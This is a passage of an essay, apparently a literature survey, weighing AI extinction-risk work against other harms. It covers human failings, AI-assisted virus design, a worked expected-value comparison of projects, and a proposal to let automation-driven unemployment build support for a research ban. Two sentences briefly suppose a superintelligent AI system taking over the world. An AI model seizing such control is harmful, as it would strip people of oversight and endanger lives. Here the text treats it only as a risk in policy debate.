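Some work doesn't require a choice between extinction and other harms. Swoboda and colleagues discuss an argument that AI could cause extinction only through human failings, such as recklessness, malice or poor foresight. On this view, there is little need to devote much effort to scenarios in which a superintelligent system takes over, because we already have good reasons to guard against these failings. They agree that guarding against human failings would reduce many serious risks, but object that we may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most, and that people can work on both.

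A common fear is that AI will help someone design a virus that kills everyone. Benthall (2026), in *The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that if such a virus is feasible, somebody might eventually make one without AI. People who fear it should therefore want stronger public health institutions, and laws that make anyone who creates such a virus liable, whether or not they used AI. Public health institutions would also help against ordinary epidemics. They would do much less about an AI system that took control of the world by other means, so they can't replace all work on extinction.

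Work of this kind can be the best choice even if it isn't the best way to prevent either harm. Suppose a project on alignment would save 5,000 lives in expectation, all from extinction, and a project on medical software would save 5,500, all from other harms. A project on pandemic defence would save 3,000 from extinction and 4,000 from lesser outbreaks. It is second in both categories, but its total of 7,000 is the highest. If we considered only extinction, we would choose the alignment project and save 2,000 fewer lives in expectation.

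Other measures against extinction would make present harms worse. Sterri and Skjelbred think mass unemployment could turn workers against AI and so build political support for a worldwide ban on dangerous research. They suggest that in the short run this might mean opposing policies that slow automation or soften its effects, though they acknowledge unrest could also bring authoritarian governments to power or make war more likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt the strategy would work. They know of no good historical example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automating an industry, and a ban in Europe might have no effect on the United States or China. Anyone who calculates the strategy's expected value has to subtract the harm to workers, which is much more certain than the ban.
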